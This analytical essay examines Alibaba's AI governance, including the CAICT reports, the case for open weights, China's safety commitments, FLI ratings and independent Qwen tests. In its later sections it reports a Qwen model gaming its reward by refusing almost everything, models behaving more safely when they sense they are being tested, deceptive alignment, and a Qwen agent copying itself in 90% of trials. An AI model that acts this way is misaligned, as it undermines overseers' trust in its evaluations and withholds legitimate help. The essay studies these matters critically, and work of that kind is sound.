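Alibaba and CESI released the third yearly report, *大模型技术发展及治理实践报告* ("Report on the Development and Governance Practices of Large Model Technology"), in December 2024. *Alibaba has provided a governance path for AI* (Liu, 2024) reports how Alibaba vice-president Qian Lei described the company's practice at a seminar that month. Alibaba first tries to build safety into the model. It screens and labels the data, adds safe text during training, and, before launch, tests how often the model's output passes for each type of risk. It then places external filters around the model in each application. Finally, it checks daily whether the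 results still meet its requirements.

These steps resemble what the Chinese filing rules require of a public service, so Qian's account does not show how far Alibaba goes beyond its legal duties. Downloaded weights include only the safety built into the model, so an outside operator has to install a filter such as Qwen3Guard and run the daily checks itself.

AliResearch's director, Yuan Yuan, approached governance through the three inputs to AI development: computing power, algorithms and data. Yuan argued that synthetic data could help models past their current limits while reducing safety concerns, if it reflects the real world. AliResearch's idea of governance thus includes finding a workable path for Chinese AI development as well as limiting harm.

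### The safety framework by Alibaba Cloud and CAICT

The most detailed technical document is Alibaba Cloud and CAICT's *大模型安全研究报告* (2024) ("Foundation Model Safety Research Report"). More than 30 organisations contributed, including Alibaba's competitors Tencent and Baidu, while Alibaba Cloud and CAICT's security institute wrote the core chapters. The report's framework starts with safety goals, derives the attributes a safe model should have, names what needs protection, and then lists four layers of measures. The four things to protect are the system, its data, its users and their behaviour, which includes all interactions with the model.

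| Layer | Main risks | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Unlawful collection, illegal content, poisoning, poor quality, too little variety | Lawful sourcing, checks on labelling, screening, synthetic data, data sets for safety training |
| Model | Errors under attack or in unusual situations, hallucinations, bias, decisions that are hard to explain | Safety tests, adversarial training, retrieval of facts, value alignment, interpretability research |
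| Platform | Flaws in software frameworks, development tools, access rules and plug-ins | Security testing, access controls, minimal permissions, human approval of sensitive actions |
| Application | Illegal output, data leaks, malicious users | Input and output filters, labels and watermarks, account monitoring, user agreements |

The thirteen attributes, which Alibaba Cloud and CAICT took from international and Chinese standards, are authenticity, diversity, accuracy, confidentiality, accountability, predictability, fairness, transparency, explainability, compliance, reliability, controllability and robustness. The first two describe the training data, and most of the others describe the model or the whole system. Controllability means that a human or another outside agent can intervene in the model's operation.

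The measures also reflect Chinese law. For example, Alibaba Cloud and CAICT recommend screening training data for the 11 kinds of illegal and nine kinds of undesirable information in China's rules on online content.

Alibaba Cloud and CAICT warn about using reinforcement learning from human feedback for value alignment. In this method, a reward model trained on people's rankings scores the answers. They note that the results depend heavily on the quality of the human labels, and that a reward model may learn a deceptive reward strategy and so produce "deceptive" alignment. A model trained this way could appear to share human values because it has learned what earns a high score.

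A simpler failure of this kind occurred in the Qwen3Guard experiments, where Qwen3-4B earned its reward by refusing almost everything. The refusal rate made that easy to see, but a model that behaves well only when it expects a reward would be much harder to detect. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT raise that problem in only one sentence, in a section on reducing hallucinations. They call for more reliable alignment methods but propose no test for deception.

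The papers reserve the label "main risk" for risks that are both likely and serious, and treat unlikely, minor ones as general risks. An unlikely but catastrophic event fits neither description. They list malicious use as a main risk, and describe cyberattacks that ordinary people could carry out as a new danger. In their outlook, they consider failures of AI systems in the chemical and nuclear industries, but they do not discuss whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

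Alibaba Cloud and CAICT propose three levels of governance. Countries would agree on the main risks and principles through the United Nations and share information about threats. Regional organisations would write guidelines or laws suited to their members, and national governments would handle detailed regulation and daily supervision. The report sets no capability threshold at which a developer should stop training a model or withhold it as too dangerous to release.

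### Is non-development the greatest risk?

Two Alibaba employees and two Tsinghua researchers discuss frontier risks more directly in their 2024 draft. They circulated it for comment, so it is neither a final text nor a statement of company policy.

The draft's four authors consider loss of control and misuse the central international issues. They use "loss of control" to mean failures caused by technical defects. If people connect models they do not fully understand to cars, robots or other machines, the consequences may be hard to foresee, impossible to trace and catastrophic. Misuse includes military applications and use by terrorists and extremists.

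This definition of loss of control leaves out the concern that a capable AI system might pursue aims of its own. The authors mention deceptive behaviour as one of the "red lines" that leading experts have proposed for AI, but they leave the choice of red lines and how to enforce them to further research. To organise that research, they propose a UN panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. The panel would meet regularly, carry out studies and publish reports to inform decisions, but the authors give it no power to halt a project.

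Their case for patience with regulation has several steps:

1. Generative AI is at an early stage, and people still understand little about how it works or what risks it brings.
2. Excitement about a new technology leads to exaggerated claims. Regulators may then treat possible risks as if they had already arrived.
3. Rules based on such claims can be excessive and discourage investment.
4. Developers and users on the front line are the first to notice the real risks. Technical progress also supplies the remedies, for example against deepfakes and AI-assisted cyberattacks.
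5. Only development can therefore solve the unknown risks that development creates, and not developing is the greatest risk.

This reasoning is persuasive for harms that people can notice early and repair, but much weaker for harms that nobody can undo. If a chatbot invents facts, its developer can study the errors and improve it, and regulators can use that experience to write better rules. Suppose a precaution costs c, and going without it leads to a harm of size H with probability p. Waiting is better only if pH is less than c. Early failures give a better estimate of p, which is useful when the harm is repairable and H is limited. In an irreversible catastrophe, H includes everything lost afterwards, and the better estimate arrives too late. The authors accept that the consequences may be unforeseeable and catastrophic, so their first step, that people understand little about the risks,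 is also a reason for caution.

The draft contains material for a good reply, since it does not call for unlimited development and supports risk management, international warning channels and emergency coordination. A badly designed rule could also slow work on defences, and delay itself causes irreversible harm. In a hospital pilot described by Huanqiu, Alibaba's software analysed over 90,000 CT scans and helped doctors find 27 cases of pancreatic cancer, which is often discovered too late. Sixteen of the pilot's patients had already had surgery. If regulation kept such a tool out of hospitals, some patients would die of cancers that it could have found.

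That reply works against broad restrictions on AI, but a rule aimed at a few dangerous capabilities would not affect a cancer-screening tool. At the launch of the 2023 white paper, Zhang Mi of Fudan University, speaking as an outside expert, suggested keeping risk within what defences can handle. A developer following that principle could continue most work and withhold a model only when its abilities exceeded the available defences. The four authors do not consider such a conditional limit. A narrow limit might even help development if, as Alibaba's head of ESG (environmental, social and governance) strategy, Liu Wei, later argued, responsible AI builds the public trust that the industry needs.

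The premise that the technology is immature can also become outdated quickly. The authors listed AI agents, which operate other software for a user, among the key issues for the next three to five years. Alibaba was testing Qwen3 on agent tasks by May 2025. A policy of waiting therefore needs a way to tell when to stop waiting, which the draft leaves to future science.

### The case for open weights

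Alibaba's public arguments for open models are mainly about access and economic growth. According to China Daily, the company wants to bring AI to more industries and make it easier to use. Liu similarly describes openness as a way to turn AI into productivity. Tsinghua and Alibaba also argue for openness on grounds of fairness, because they expect open technology and market competition to narrow the gap between countries with strong AI industries and those without. In the draft, they also praise DAMO Academy's SeaLLMs, models for Southeast Asian languages such as Thai and Vietnamese, for serving people whom AI developers had neglected.

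The World Internet Conference working group says that a company that starts from an open model avoids the initial cost of training one and keeps full control of its private data. The group also warns that flaws in any base model can spread to the products built on it, and that developers who adapt a model may not understand the whole system.

Alibaba also has a commercial interest in these arguments, because it sells cloud computing and more use of Qwen can bring it more customers. That is a reason to look closely at the risks the arguments leave out, though it does not make the arguments wrong.

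The main concern is that some decisions, such as releasing a model openly, cannot be reversed. Liu reports that downloads of Alibaba's open models had passed 100 million by the end of 2024. If researchers later discovered that one of these models gave substantial help with a weapon, Alibaba could correct its own service and remove the files from download sites, but it could not recall existing copies.

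Alibaba's legal terms place much of the responsibility on users. Alibaba Cloud's *AIGC模型开源特别条款*, its special terms for some open generative models, states that the company tries to make the models safe but does not guarantee their safety or legal compliance, and accepts no liability for their output. Such disclaimers are common in open-source licences. Alibaba Cloud also reserves the right to withdraw a model at any time. The terms cover free models for study and non-commercial use, so they do not describe Qwen3's licence, which allows commercial use.

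The rules for using Qwen on Alibaba's website have the same limitation. They prohibit fraud, human trafficking, exploiting children, invading privacy, and promoting violence or terrorism. They also prohibit inferring people's emotions at work or in education unless the law permits it, a restriction close to one in the EU's AI Act. They require a qualified professional to review any output used for medical, legal or financial decisions. The list does not name biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, though the general ban on causing harm presumably covers them.

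Alibaba enforces these rules through automated checks, human reviewers and user reports. It can issue warnings, remove content, restrict accounts, suspend access or take legal action. Most of these methods depend on Alibaba running the service, and Qwen3's Apache 2.0 licence does not include the website's list of prohibited uses.

The best defence of Alibaba's approach is that its models have brought large benefits and that closed models would not prevent most everyday misuse. Fraudsters have other tools, and a hospital or small company may have no affordable alternative to an open model. Independent researchers can also find faults in open models, as Young and others did with Qwen3Guard. This defence is strong for models that add little to what a malicious user could already do, but it weakens as models become more capable, because the possible harm grows and released weights cannot be recalled.

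Alibaba publishes the weights of some Qwen models and keeps others, such as Qwen-Max, closed. A developer could make this decision on safety grounds, testing each model for dangerous capabilities and publishing the weights only if the results were acceptable. The Alibaba Cloud and CAICT report, the draft with Tsinghua and the Qwen use policy do not require a model to pass such a test before publication.

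## The December 2024 safety commitments and what outside assessments show

In December 2024 Alibaba and 16 other Chinese companies signed the China AI Safety Commitments. CAICT, the government-affiliated institute that had written a safety report with Alibaba Cloud three months earlier, drafted the text, and the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA, 2024) published it.

The pledge is voluntary. The signatories call it self-regulation and accept the oversight "of all stakeholders", but the text sets no deadlines or penalties and appoints nobody to check compliance.

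### The six commitments

Each company promises the following:

1. **Safety teams and risk management.** It appoints a leader responsible for AI safety and a specialist team to assess risks. It sets its own risk baselines, manages risk throughout development and deployment, and takes appropriate safety measures for open-source releases.
2. **Model testing.** Specialists attack each model before its release or update to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. For large models, the tests concentrate on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on uses in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
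3. **Data protection.** It looks for poisoned training data and deals with it promptly. It also encrypts operational data, restricts access, and prevents models from revealing business secrets or private information.
4. **Infrastructure security.** It monitors the hardware and software that run its AI systems, tests them regularly with simulated attacks, and prepares an emergency procedure with clear responsibilities.
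5. **Transparency.** It discloses its safety practices and explains what its models can do, where they are suitable and where they fall short. It warns the public of risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means.
6. **Safety research.** It studies the risks of new applications such as AI agents and robots, including bias and "uncontrollable elements", and shares the findings.

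The clause on open-source releases is the most relevant to Qwen. The Chinese wording (开源时采取相应的安全措施) applies when a company releases a model, which is the last time Alibaba controls the weights. But the text does not say which measures are appropriate. Alibaba could point to Qwen3's refusal training, or to the guard models it released five months after Qwen3, and nobody could show that either was insufficient.

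The third and fourth commitments mostly protect people who use Alibaba's own services, not those who use a downloaded Qwen model on another company's servers.

Alibaba published the Qwen3 technical report five months after signing the commitments, and the report includes no safety benchmark. The omission does not break the second commitment, which requires tests but not publication of the results. It fits less well with the fifth, although a company can meet part of that commitment through a service agreement. The wording is loose enough that a general warning in the terms of use might count as informing the public.

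### New signatories, a revised text and company disclosures

The first 17 signatories included most of the large Chinese developers, among them Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). In early 2025, Concordia AI, a group that follows Chinese AI safety policy, noted in its review *AI Safety in China* that the pledge had no timeline and that its implementation details were unclear.

CnAISDA published the revised text, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese universities and research institutes that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that CnAISDA does not test models itself, though several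 of its members do.

The first five commitments stayed essentially the same. The sixth no longer mentions agents or robots, but signatories now promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios. A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation, public education and skills training.

These changes bring the pledge closer to frontier risks, but the new text doesn't name any, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that it doesn't define them either. The drafters knew of examples, because CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the same session that AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

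Five more companies had signed by then: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment company ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. This brought the total to 22, and it was still 22 in January 2026.

In March 2025, CAICT began collecting examples of the signatories' practices. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) ("Research Report on AI Safety Governance") says that 18 companies took part and that their disclosures produced 43 typical practices. These include practices on team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. Concordia AI considered the published summaries relatively generic and found little in them about individual companies.

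CAICT does not name the 18 companies in its report, so Alibaba's participation is unconfirmed. It does mention that Alibaba has set up an organisation for AI safety governance, which is some evidence that the company is acting on the first commitment.

CAICT also cites Alibaba as an example of a company that sets clear limits, which in Alibaba's case are compliance requirements on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. For frontier risks, it cites OpenAI, which grades models by risk and restricts the deployment of those in the higher grades. CAICT thanks Alibaba for supporting the report, so the company presumably had a chance to mention any frontier-risk limits it had.

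When CAICT launched the revised text, it said it would support implementation through disclosures and testing. Its January 2026 report still describes testing whether the disclosures are true as future work.

AIIA and CAICT run a general test, the AI Safety Benchmark, with more than 30 other organisations. It has over a million test items and uses more than 20 attack methods. The first version, from April 2024, dealt mainly with content, data security and ethics, though Concordia AI notes that it included some questions on hazardous chemicals and hostility to humanity. The second version added a category for frontier risks. CAICT gives no scores by company in its report, so outsiders cannot yet use the benchmark to judge Qwen.

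If the safety commitments follow the path of AIIA's earlier work, Alibaba may eventually have to meet a stricter version of them by law. CAICT belongs to China's industry ministry, and AIIA's recommendations and joint pledge of 2019 and 2020 became a foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025).

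### Comparison with the Seoul commitments

In May 2024, seven months before the Chinese pledge, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Singer finds similar and sometimes identical language in the two documents, for example on red-teaming and transparency, and thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The documents differ most on what a company should do about a very dangerous model.

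| | China AI Safety Commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Companies disclose their safety practices, with no set document | Companies publish a safety framework that explains how they assess risks |
| Thresholds | Companies set their own risk baselines and need not publish them | Companies define when a severe risk would be intolerable |
| Deployment above the threshold | No promise | Companies do not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the threshold |

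The Chinese text has more detail on data and infrastructure, and a specific line on open-source releases. Singer suggests that it leaves out red lines because the Chinese government wanted AI to support economic growth and did not want to appear to overregulate it. That would match the view in Alibaba's draft paper with Tsinghua that not developing AI is the greatest risk.

Alibaba does not appear to have joined the Seoul commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, bringing the total to 20. CAICT gives the same total for September 2025, and the UK government's page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows no update after 7 February 2025. Alibaba has invested in Zhipu and MiniMax. Singer reports that the organisers approached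 Chinese companies before the summit but does not say whether Alibaba was one of them.

Signing the Seoul commitments would not have guaranteed much. Zhipu signed them but still had not published a safety framework two years later, in mid-2026. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written after the Shanghai conference, states that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

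The Seoul commitments are nevertheless easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework and whether it contains thresholds, and can criticise the company if it has not. Alibaba could follow the Chinese text closely and still leave outsiders very little to check.

### Company ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the most detailed public rating of Alibaba's safety practices. For each edition of its index, it collects evidence on several dozen indicators in six areas. Independent experts then grade each company in the areas they know, on a scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3), and decide how to weigh the indicators. The institute averages their grades in each area, then averages the six results to get the overall score.

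The institute rates the cloud division, Alibaba Cloud, which received a D- in both of the latest editions.

| Area | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | F |
| Current harms | D+ | C- |
| Safety frameworks | F | D- |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | D- |
| Information sharing | D+ | D |
| Overall | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Rank | 8th of 8 | 6th of 9 |

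Existential safety covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Alibaba's F in this category is common. Five of the eight companies received an F in 2025, as did six of nine in 2026. Anthropic had the highest overall grade in both editions, a C+.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits Alibaba Cloud with contributing to China's binding standards for watermarking AI-generated content. It recommends that the company publish a safety framework, basic model evaluations and a whistleblower protection policy, and improve its results on truthfulness, fairness and safety tests.

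In 2026 the institute praised Alibaba's benchmark results, which were better than it had expected, and found the company more open than its peers about how its models misbehave. It also noted that both the Qwen team and a separate Alibaba security team work on safety. But Alibaba still had not published a framework. The institute attributed the company's rating largely to Chinese regulation and criticised Chinese developers that simply defer to government guidance on extreme risks.

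Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey in either year. The questions covered whistleblowing, outside testing before release, internal use of models, and safety teams, subjects on which companies publish little. Z.ai answered both times, so Chinese companies can evidently take part. But answering does not guarantee a good grade, since Z.ai scored 0.88 in 2026, almost the same as Alibaba.

The 2026 edition also considers military uses of AI. The institute notes that Alibaba Cloud denies American allegations of ties to the Chinese military.

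Scores in individual areas are more informative than the overall ranking. In December 2025, only 0.19 points separated the bottom five companies. If Alibaba had received Meta's score for safety frameworks (1.62 instead of 0.55), its overall score would have risen to about 1.16, moving it from eighth place to fifth. Alibaba's fall from 0.98 to 0.87 is too small to show that its practices got worse, because the institute added two indicators and changed the panel between editions.

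The choice of indicators also affects the result. Five of the ten information-sharing indicators concern voluntary cooperation: reporting to the G7, signing the EU's code of practice, joining the Seoul commitments, answering the survey, and endorsing the institute's own call to prohibit superintelligence. The Chinese commitments are not on the list. A developer could reasonably disagree with the institute's call and still test its models carefully.

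The institute relies mainly on public documents and acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. Chinese filing rules require some testing, so the F for risk assessment does not mean that Alibaba does none. Concordia AI explains that regulators also get access to a public chatbot before launch. But the official tests deal mainly with illegal content, discrimination and similar concerns, so they are weak evidence that the company has examined frontier risks.

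The low grade for safety frameworks is better founded. A published framework commits a company to act in a certain way and lets others hold it to that. Alibaba may well have internal rules for dangerous models, but users and foreign governments cannot rely on rules they have not seen.

### Independent tests of Qwen models

The institute's grades for current harms are based partly on tests of the models. In December 2025 it evaluated Qwen3-Max as Alibaba's flagship. It used TrustLLM and two Stanford benchmarks, one for general safety and one based on government rules and company policies. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, supported further tests of deception, harmful behaviour, overconfidence, resistance to jailbreaks and help with biological weapons.

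The experts gave Alibaba 1.43 points for current harms, which put it fifth of eight. Anthropic was first with 2.43 and xAI last with 0.57. The experts considered privacy, watermarks and protection against harmful retraining as well as test results. One of them advised readers to take the benchmarks "with a grain of salt" because they are narrow and developers sometimes game them.

The choice of Qwen3-Max is a larger problem for judging Alibaba's open releases, because that model belongs to the closed Qwen-Max line. Its results are weak evidence about the models that people download. Users can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and a test of the original does not cover the altered copies.

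Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has tested for frontier risks more directly. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI, along with a technical report on 18 Chinese and foreign models, including several from the Qwen family. According to Concordia AI, the framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. It sets early-warning indicators and red lines for these risks.

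The laboratory found that none of the 18 models had crossed a red line, but for biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of them had passed the early-warning level. These results are mildly reassuring about the Qwen models of the time. The assessment also weakens any argument that thresholds are impractical for Chinese developers, because a Chinese institute had written some and applied them to Alibaba's models. Alibaba had not published any thresholds of its own.

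Researchers at Fudan University reported in December 2024 that an AI agent built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct created a working copy of itself in 90% of trials.

A model can also score well on a safety test because it detects that it is being tested. CAICT cites research in which models with strong reasoning and memory behaved more safely under evaluation than in realistic use, particularly reasoning models of 32 to 671 billion parameters. QwQ-32B and the largest Qwen3 model are in that size range. Their size does not prove that they behave this way, but testers should check for it before trusting a high safety score.

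Test results also become outdated quickly. Each generation of Qwen had new training data or new post-training, either of which can change what a model can do and what it refuses. A result for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct still applies to the copies of that model in use, but evaluators have to repeat the test to learn whether it holds for a newer model.
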